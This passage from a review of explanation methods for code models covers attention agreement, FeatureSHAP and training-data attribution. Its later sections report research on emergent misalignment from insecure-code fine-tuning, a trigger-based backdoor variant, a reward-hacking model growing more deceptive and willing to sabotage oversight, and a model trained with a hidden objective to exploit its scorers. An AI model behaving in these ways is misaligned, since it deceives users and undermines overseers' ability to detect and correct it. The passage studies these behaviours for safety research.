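| PolyCoder-2.7B | 5.6% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| GPT-J-6B | 11.6% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| InCoder-1.3B | 15.2% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 23.7% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Agreement with programmers was a poor guide to how many tasks a model solved. CodeParrot solved the fewest tasks but had the highest agreement under BERT masking, and its last-layer attention agreed even better, with an alpha of 0.48. GPT-4 solved by far the most and had the lowest agreement under BERT masking. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may reason differently from programmers. But GPT-4 had the highest agreement under SHAP, so its low agreement under BERT masking may come from the method. When a word is masked, a strong model may infer the original from the rest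 of the description and write much the same program, so the method would give an important word a low score.

They also examined 211 incorrect programs from CodeGen and GPT-4 and judged that attention patterns explained 57 of them. In one, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's program required at least one "b", and none of the words in "followed by zero or more" were among its highest-scoring words.

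In 25 of the 57 cases, however, the model gave weight to the right word but wrote code that did not fit its meaning. For example, "bell" scored highly in a request for the nth Bell number, but CodeGen wrote a function for factorials. Overlooked words therefore account for only 32 of the 211 errors, or about 15%. Even that figure is uncertain, because Kou and colleagues did not check how often the models overlooked such words and still wrote correct programs. The patterns explained 31% of CodeGen's errors but only 8% of GPT-4's.

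### Why low agreement does not make an explanation unfaithful

Where people look in code is not evidence of what determined a model's output. If programmers look mainly at the length check in `set_name` but the detector responds only to `strcpy`, a faithful explanation will not match where the programmers looked. Low agreement can mean that the explanation is unfaithful, that the model works differently from people, or both.

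Records of human attention can also mislead. Eye-tracking and unblurring measure where people look, but people may look at a line for a long time because it is confusing and only briefly at a familiar line that determines the answer. Asking people to mark important words avoids this problem, but it records what they consider important, which may differ from what they used.

Li and colleagues' *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) compared SHAP scores with eye-tracking data during code summarisation and found no statistically significant relationship. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* cites the study as evidence that developers find explanations inconsistent with their own reasoning. That overstates the finding, because eye-tracking doesn't measure what people think of an explanation.

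To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to test the explanation against the model, for instance by changing the highlighted code. The explanation's disagreement with programmers is evidence about the model only if the explanation passes that test.

### Scoring larger parts of the input

FeatureSHAP, the method that *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* introduces, tries to make explanations easier to follow by scoring whole requirements or statements instead of tokens. It has three components:

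1. A splitter divides the input into parts. For source code, it uses the syntax tree to separate the function's header from each top-level statement. For a written request, GPT-4.1-mini finds the parts and must preserve the original text exactly.
2. A modifier removes different combinations of parts and runs the code model on what remains.
3. A comparator measures how similar each new output is to the original. It uses CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow, for code and BERTScore, which compares meaning, for summaries.

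FeatureSHAP then estimates Shapley values from these similarities. Splitting `set_name` this way would give four parts: the header, the `if` statement, the call to `strcpy` and the final `return`. These parts have only 16 possible combinations, whereas the function's individual tokens have billions.

Using a language model as the splitter adds some uncertainty because the scores depend on how it divides each request. The researchers ran it ten times on each request, and on average 86% of the runs gave the most common division. All ten runs agreed for at least half of the requests, but for the least stable request, the most common division appeared only twice. The splitter's divisions were closer to one human annotator's than divisions at sentence boundaries were.

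To test fidelity, the researchers inserted an irrelevant part into each input and kept only the cases in which the model's output did not change. A good explainer should score that part close to zero. In the harder version of the test, the irrelevant part came from another task in the same benchmark. The table shows its average share of the total score under FeatureSHAP, TokenSHAP (a token-level method whose scores they added up for each part) and GPT-5-mini, which they simply asked to assign scores.

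| Task and model | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.8% | 9.8% | 2.5% | 14.6% |
| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 2.5% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 16.3% |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.7% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 16.6% |
| Summarisation, GPT-4.1-nano | 3.5% | 12.3% | 3.1% | 19.0% |

FeatureSHAP clearly beats TokenSHAP, but the test favours FeatureSHAP. The researchers had selected cases in which the whole irrelevant part made no difference to the output, and FeatureSHAP removes that part as a whole. TokenSHAP removes single tokens and leaves fragments of the irrelevant sentence, which might change the output. GPT-5-mini did about as well as FeatureSHAP without running the code model, presumably because the text alone showed which part was irrelevant. Giving irrelevant text a low score is therefore weak evidence that a method describes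 the model's behaviour.

The selection also left only 54 of the 1,140 generation tasks for GPT-4.1-nano. The test does not measure whether FeatureSHAP ranks the influential parts correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that giving irrelevant parts low scores is necessary but not sufficient.

The savings in computation are more convincing:

| Average per explanation, GPT-4.1-nano | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
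|---|---|---|
| Generation: altered inputs | 7 | 142 |
| Generation: time | 15 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Generation: price | $0.002 | $0.015 |
| Summarisation: price | less than $0.0002 | $0.005 |

Some of the saving comes from testing only the "essential combinations". Seven parts have 128 combinations, so seven runs give only a rough estimate of the Shapley values and can miss effects that depend on several parts together.

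### Whether programmers like explanations

The researchers also surveyed 37 people about FeatureSHAP. They describe the participants as practitioners, but 18 were doctoral students, eight were master's students and only seven worked in industry. Each participant rated six explanations of GPT-4.1-nano's outputs, three for generated code and three for summaries, on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations used darker highlighting for higher-scoring parts.

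The median rating was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, on both tasks. The faithfulness rating measures plausibility, because participants judged whether the darkest parts were the most important ones behind the output but could not run the model on altered inputs to check. The usefulness rating is better evidence, because people can judge whether they found an explanation helpful, though participants had no other explanation to compare it with.

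Kou and colleagues compared explanations by showing 22 students, who had an average of 5.6 years of programming experience, eight tasks, each with the program CodeGen had written for it. For each task, the students saw the ten tokens that scored highest under each of three methods (SHAP, a gradient method and attention weights). They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 without being told which method had produced it.

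| | SHAP | Gradients | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches my own attention | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.62 |
| I would want to see this when using a code model | 5.04 | 4.56 | 3.48 |

The students preferred SHAP and thought it matched their attention best. But across the full set of tasks, the alpha between SHAP and the words programmers marked was only 0.17 for CodeGen, compared with 0.31 for the gradient method. The eight tasks may have been unusual, or the students may have judged the match by something other than word overlap. Either way, people's judgments of how well an explanation matches their attention can differ from the measured match.

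Liking an explanation did not necessarily make the students trust the model. After seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 students still expressed a lack of trust. This was sensible, since CodeGen solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks in the full set, and an explanation that made everyone trust such a model would be harmful.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

A useful explanation should help programmers accept correct code and reject faulty code. Participants in the FeatureSHAP survey said whether the highlighting would help them accept, modify or reject an output, but the survey did not measure whether their decisions were right. One participant said the highlighting would lead them to write a better prompt. Another worried about accepting code that followed only the highlighted parts of the prompt.

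That second concern matters because a low score has two possible meanings. Suppose a programmer asks for a file search that ignores capitalization, and this requirement gets a score near zero. The model may have failed to account for the requirement, or it may have been going to produce a search that ignores capitalization anyway, in which case removing the requirement would change nothing. The highlighting can suggest what to check, but programmers still have to read or test the code to find out which happened.

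Researchers could measure the benefit by giving programmers generated functions, some of which omit a requirement, and comparing how many faults they find and how long they take with FeatureSHAP, random highlighting and no highlighting. Random highlighting is needed because any highlighting might make people read more carefully. The test of counterfactual explanations at Facebook had no such comparison.

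The later WheaCha study provides better evidence because it compared how accurately people identified faulty models when given different explanations. But it reports an advantage for WheaCha as a whole, so it doesn't show whether similar training programs help more than the highlighted fragment. The earlier WheaCha survey showed people training programs but collected only ratings.

One student in Kou and colleagues' study wanted the model to give reasons for its code, such as "the reference code." Neither that study nor the FeatureSHAP survey tested such examples or showed participants features or circuits from inside a network. The students saw scores calculated from attention weights only as highlighted words in the task description, so their ratings don't show whether programmers could use an account of what the network computes.

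## Explaining the same behaviour from data and from internals

A complete explanation of the warning about `set_name` would identify both the training functions that led the detector to associate `strcpy` with danger and the part of the network that stores the association. Researchers have rarely looked for both in the same model. Among methods made for code models, WheaCha comes closest, but its designers never tested their claim that it finds a prediction's root cause in the training data. The other studies examine general-purpose language models, image classifiers or a small network that does arithmetic. The most relevant to programming examine language models that misbehave outside programming after learning to write insecure code.

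### A language model fine-tuned on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes produced malicious advice or arguments that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment because the training data contained no such views. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code model.

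They varied the training data to find out what caused the effect:

| Training data | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in answer to ordinary requests | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | No |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Only when the trigger is present |

The comparison with the security class is the most informative because the answers contain the same flawed code, so the code alone can't be the cause. In the ordinary version, the user asks for a working program and receives one with a hidden weakness. In the class version, the user asks for flawed code to teach with and receives it. Searching the answers for vulnerable code would not distinguish the two datasets.

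In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write a correct and an insecure answer to each of the original coding requests. They also produced 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. Insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice, perhaps partly because models trained on it tended to answer ordinary questions with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned.

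Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer it writes, also caused misalignment when the score rewarded wrong answers. A model can therefore become misaligned without copying the wording of malicious examples. But a model that learned to cheat on the tests in real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Results from datasets of deliberately bad code may therefore not apply to the faults that code models pick up in ordinary training.

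### The account from the model's internals

The data controls show what triggers the change, but they leave open why flawed Python should affect a model's answers about humanity. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's hidden states before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer's activations.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
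3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
4. They read the texts that activated each of these ten features most.

The strongest was feature 10, named for its place in the ranking, which the paper describes as a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation rose in every misaligned model examined, whether the training data contained insecure code or bad advice.

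Insecure code and dangerous car advice share almost no words, but training on either one strengthens the same feature. This accounts for why such different data can produce the same behaviour, which the data controls leave unexplained. Among the models in the study, the feature's rise on a single question was also enough to tell the misaligned ones from the others.

The ten features came from a search through 1,000 candidates, so selection could explain some of their apparent strength. A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), provides the missing control. The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on harmful or harmless advice about medicine, law and security. For each model, they selected about 30 features by reading descriptions of those that had changed most. In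 three of the models, they compared the selected features with 50 random ones from the same pool.

| Model | Mean misalignment, selected features | Mean misalignment, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The selected features clearly have more effect, although only a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment. The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning didn't predict how well steering with it would work, so a large change doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment.

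Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning it on harmful advice produced them at most 35% of the time. This shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to the misalignment from fine-tuning.

Misalignment may also involve the loss of normal behaviour. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature whose activation fell most in misaligned models represents the helpful assistant, and restoring it lowered the misalignment score below 1%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that models trained on insecure code gave answers near the top of the rating scale, unlike base models asked to play toxic characters. This is a different problem for the toxic-persona account, because the two sets of answers should look more alike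 if fine-tuning simply switched on such a character.

Each account gives developers information that the other lacks. A developer who knew only about feature 10 could monitor or suppress it, but would not learn that changing the user's request prevents the problem even when the code in the answer stays the same. Knowing only about the requests would be enough to repair that dataset, but would give the developer no reason to expect the same outcome from fine-tuning on wrong answers about car maintenance. If the persona account is right, fine-tuning on code for the security class should leave feature 10 almost unchanged, since an assistant that supplies flawed code on request is not acting maliciously.

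Researchers can also repair the model through either its training data or its internals. Wang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code, with no need to locate a feature.

### Looking for the persona in web pages

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona that already exists, the persona must come from earlier training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning. The directions therefore don't merely describe the misaligned model, but this method doesn't identify the texts that created them.

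Vetter and colleagues looked for those texts. The developers of the four models had not disclosed the pre-training data, so the researchers ranked a million documents from an open web corpus by how strongly each activated the harmful features. The top documents contained many stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

This resembles WheaCha's second stage, but Vetter and colleagues also tested the link by fine-tuning models on the documents they had found. The human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Training on the same content did cause it, even in other models, after a language model rewrote the content as instructions and responses.

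The negative result doesn't prove that such stories had no part in creating the features. A model that already predicts these stories well will change little when it sees them again, and it learns less directly from stories how to answer a question. A better test would be to leave the stories out of pre-training and see whether the features still form. The result does show that a text can strongly activate a feature without producing the behaviour the feature controls. This is also a reason to doubt that WheaCha's similar programs cause a prediction.

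### Concept Influence

Activation alone is a weak guide to what training on an example will do. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore combine a direction inside the model with an influence function. An ordinary influence function is tied to the loss on one particular answer. For the insecure-code model, that answer might mention slavery, money and a famous speech, and the highest-ranked examples might match any of these subjects. Concept Influence replaces this loss with the strength of a chosen direction v in the hidden state a(x). For a training example z:

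influence of z on v = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is again the Hessian. A positive result means that giving z more weight would strengthen the concept for the test input x. A researcher studying the detector that flagged `set_name` could take v from a probe for length checks and rank the fine-tuning functions by their effect on that signal.

The calculation is expensive, so Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper versions. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, and do the same with the matrix that relates the training example's gradients to the test input's. They then approximate the remaining gradient with a difference between hidden states:

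- projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]
- vector filter = v · a(training answer)

Suppose one training answer scores 3.0 along an "evil" direction and the model's own answer to the same request scores 2.8. For a second request, the scores are 1.5 and 0.1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. The projection differences are 0.2 and 1.4, so ranking by difference puts the second higher, which makes more sense for predicting what fine-tuning will change. Calculating the difference takes longer because the model has to write an answer to every request.

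| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures leave out the cost of approximating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

For the main test, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. One contained secure and insecure code, and the other three covered opinions, medical advice and school mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the examples with each method, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and trained again. A language model then scored the new model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

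Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the score, and training only on those examples raised it. For Qwen, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute were competitive when the harmful data resembled the test questions, but were unreliable on mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), however, one of these methods, the projection difference, worked best on opinions and medical advice.

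The insecure-code results need more caution. Qwen's evil score was only about 1 after training on the full mixed dataset, but roughly ten times that after training on the highest-ranked examples. Part of that increase could be due to leaving out the secure half of the data, because Wang and colleagues found that misalignment depends on the share of wrong answers. Training on a random selection of the insecure examples would show how much the ranking adds. Llama did not become misaligned on insecure code, and without reference to the model, a list of harmful examples cannot explain why the same dataset affects one model and not another.

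They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best on this real data. Training on the 5% it ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

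### Mechanistic Data Attribution

Concept Influence starts from a direction that represents a behaviour. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) starts instead from a part of the network, such as an attention head, and searches for the training examples that formed it.

Their main example is the induction head, which copies patterns from earlier in the text. If a file contains `items.append` and the model later reaches `items.`, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of `append`. To trace such a head, they measure how well it does this on a set of test sequences. Call that measure m. The influence of a training example z is

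influence of z on the head = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m

where the gradients and the Hessian cover only the head's own parameters. This makes the calculation smaller, but it misses indirect effects. Induction heads depend on earlier heads that record which token came before each position, and an example can help an induction head by improving one of those.

They tested the method on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training examples from the period when the heads formed, then retrained the models through that period without the most influential examples, or with extra copies of them. Removing at most 10% of the examples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating the influential examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible examples, because retraining changed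 the part of the network that the method was supposed to explain.

The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database records, program code and even meaningless strings that repeated the same few letters. Developers cleaning a corpus might well remove such strings.

The examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples, and they kept developing even when training ignored 95% of the examples in the period. An induction head reduces the loss on almost any text with repetition, so no small set of documents is responsible for it. Tracing a code model's induction heads to its training data would probably give a similar result.

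Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 influential examples and write programs to generate more text of the same kind. Adding this artificial text strengthened the heads in every model:

| Model trained | Model used to find the patterns | Head score without added text | Head score with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
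| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 |

Patterns from the smallest model helped the largest model more than the largest model's own patterns did. This suggests that people who lack the resources to analyse a large model could analyse a smaller one instead, although the largest model here had only 160 million parameters.

The models' ability to use information from earlier in a text rose and fell with the heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support that ability, but accept that other factors may contribute. Repetitive text in the retraining data could also improve other parts of the network that use context. Switching off the heads in the retrained models would help isolate the heads' contribution.

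The experiments on OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, ranked training examples but did not include retraining, and the work on sparse autoencoder features consists of a few examples. So there is no evidence from retraining yet that the method works for a feature such as a toxic persona or a "guarded copy".

### ExPLAIND

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide a model's output among its parameters, training examples and training steps all at once. Each training step changes the parameters a little, and each change in the parameters changes the output. Adding up all these changes gives the difference between the trained model and the untrained one:

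f(x) after training = f(x) before training − Σ ψ(s, i, k) − effect of weight decay

Here ψ(s, i, k) is the contribution of training example k, through parameter i, at step s. It equals the amount the example moved the parameter, multiplied by the average slope of the output along that step. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, has its own terms. The formula also covers training with AdamW.

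The fitted line y = θx from the discussion of influence functions makes a small example. Start at θ = 0 and take two steps of ordinary gradient descent on the sum of the losses, with a learning rate of 0.05. The table divides the prediction for x = 4:

| | From (1,1) | From (2,2) | From (3,6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.60 | 4.60 |
| Step 2 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
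| Both steps | 0.17 | 0.68 | 5.13 | 5.98 |

The shares add up exactly to the prediction of 5.98. But taking the same two steps without the point (3,6) gives a prediction of 1.75, a fall of 4.23, which is less than that point's share of 5.13. The fall is smaller because the other two points would have raised the prediction more in the second step. The shares exactly describe the training that took place, but not what would have happened with different data.

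In a real network, the formula has to approximate the average slope along each step using several points. With 100 points, it reproduced every classification by an image network, a digit classifier and a Transformer that does modular addition. With ten points, it reproduced only 75% of the Transformer's classifications.

Eichin and colleagues tested the parameter scores by deleting low-scoring weights from the digit classifier. The remaining network was about as accurate as one produced by a standard method that retrains after each round of deletion, and its outputs stayed closer to the original's. In a test of the effect of removing training data, the scores did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, another gradient method, but none of the methods did well. Eichin and colleagues state that ExPLAIND isn't designed to give causal explanations.

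It was more successful in showing how learning progressed. The Transformer for modular addition memorised its training examples by about step 800 but could not answer new ones until about step 1,900. According to the scores, the middle layers first developed a general method, and the outer layers then adapted to it. Eichin and colleagues tested this by copying the trained middle layers into an otherwise untrained network, which learned to answer new examples within 200 steps.

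Storing every contribution is impossible for most code models. A detector with 100 million parameters, trained on 22,000 functions for 5,000 steps, would have about 10¹⁶ contributions for one output. For EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues summed the contributions across examples in advance and used only 37 checkpoints. They also replaced the original training batches with a new batch of similar composition. They found that MLP layers drove early learning and that attention layers became more important after about 60,000 steps, but they could not trace anything to a particular document.

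### Four teams looking for a hidden objective

These methods are worth the effort only if they help people find problems they don't already know about. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is a rare test of this. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score answers during training, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

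The result fits the idea that access matters, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance of it being the team with only queries. The successful teams had both weights and data, so the comparison can't show which was more useful. A larger study would need teams with only the weights and teams with only the data. The model was also not a code model, and a hidden objective may leave different traces from a shortcut such as `strcpy`.

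### What outsiders can do

Access to models and their training data also shaped the research on insecure code. Betley and colleagues could compare how different datasets affected GPT-4o, although its weights are private, because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model on their own examples. Only OpenAI could look for the persona inside GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues could look for it in models with public weights, but they had to substitute other web pages for the original training data.

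*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 95 publications. It distinguishes open-weight models from closed-weight ones and finds many degrees of disclosure in between. It concludes that researchers can link knowledge in a model's parameters to its sources only when the developer discloses both the parameters and the sources.

Outsiders who have the training data but not the weights can train a substitute model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, calculated TRAK scores on substitute models and checked how well the scores predicted the real model's outputs after retraining on random subsets of the data. For GPT-2, a substitute with the same architecture and size gave a rank correlation of 0.17, the smaller DistilGPT2 gave 0.16, and a version with 3% of the parameters gave 0.10. All three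 correlations are low, but using a smaller substitute reduced them surprisingly little.

A substitute with the wrong architecture did much worse. For an image network called ResNet-9, the correlation fell from 0.32 when the substitute had the same architecture to 0.05 when it was a simple multi-layer network. Training the substitutes to imitate the real model's outputs barely helped, so querying the real model could not make up for not knowing its architecture.

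In the table, a fully open model, such as StarCoderBase, has public weights and training data. An open-weight model has public weights but not public training data. Outsiders can only query a closed model and sometimes fine-tune it. "Own data" means that outsiders can apply the method to examples they add through fine-tuning, but not to the developer's original data.

| Approach | What it requires | Fully open | Open-weight | Closed |
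|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the input and comparing outputs | Queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention, gradients, probes and interventions | Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searching for copied code | Outputs and training data | Yes | Only in public substitutes | Only in public substitutes |
| Influence functions and Concept Influence | Weights and training data | Yes | Own data | No |
| TracIn and ExPLAIND | Training data and checkpoints | If checkpoints are public | Own data | No |
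| Mechanistic Data Attribution | Training data and checkpoints from when the unit formed | If checkpoints are public | Own data | No |
| Removing examples and retraining | Training data and computation for retraining | Small models or fine-tuning | Own data | Own data, if the provider offers fine-tuning |
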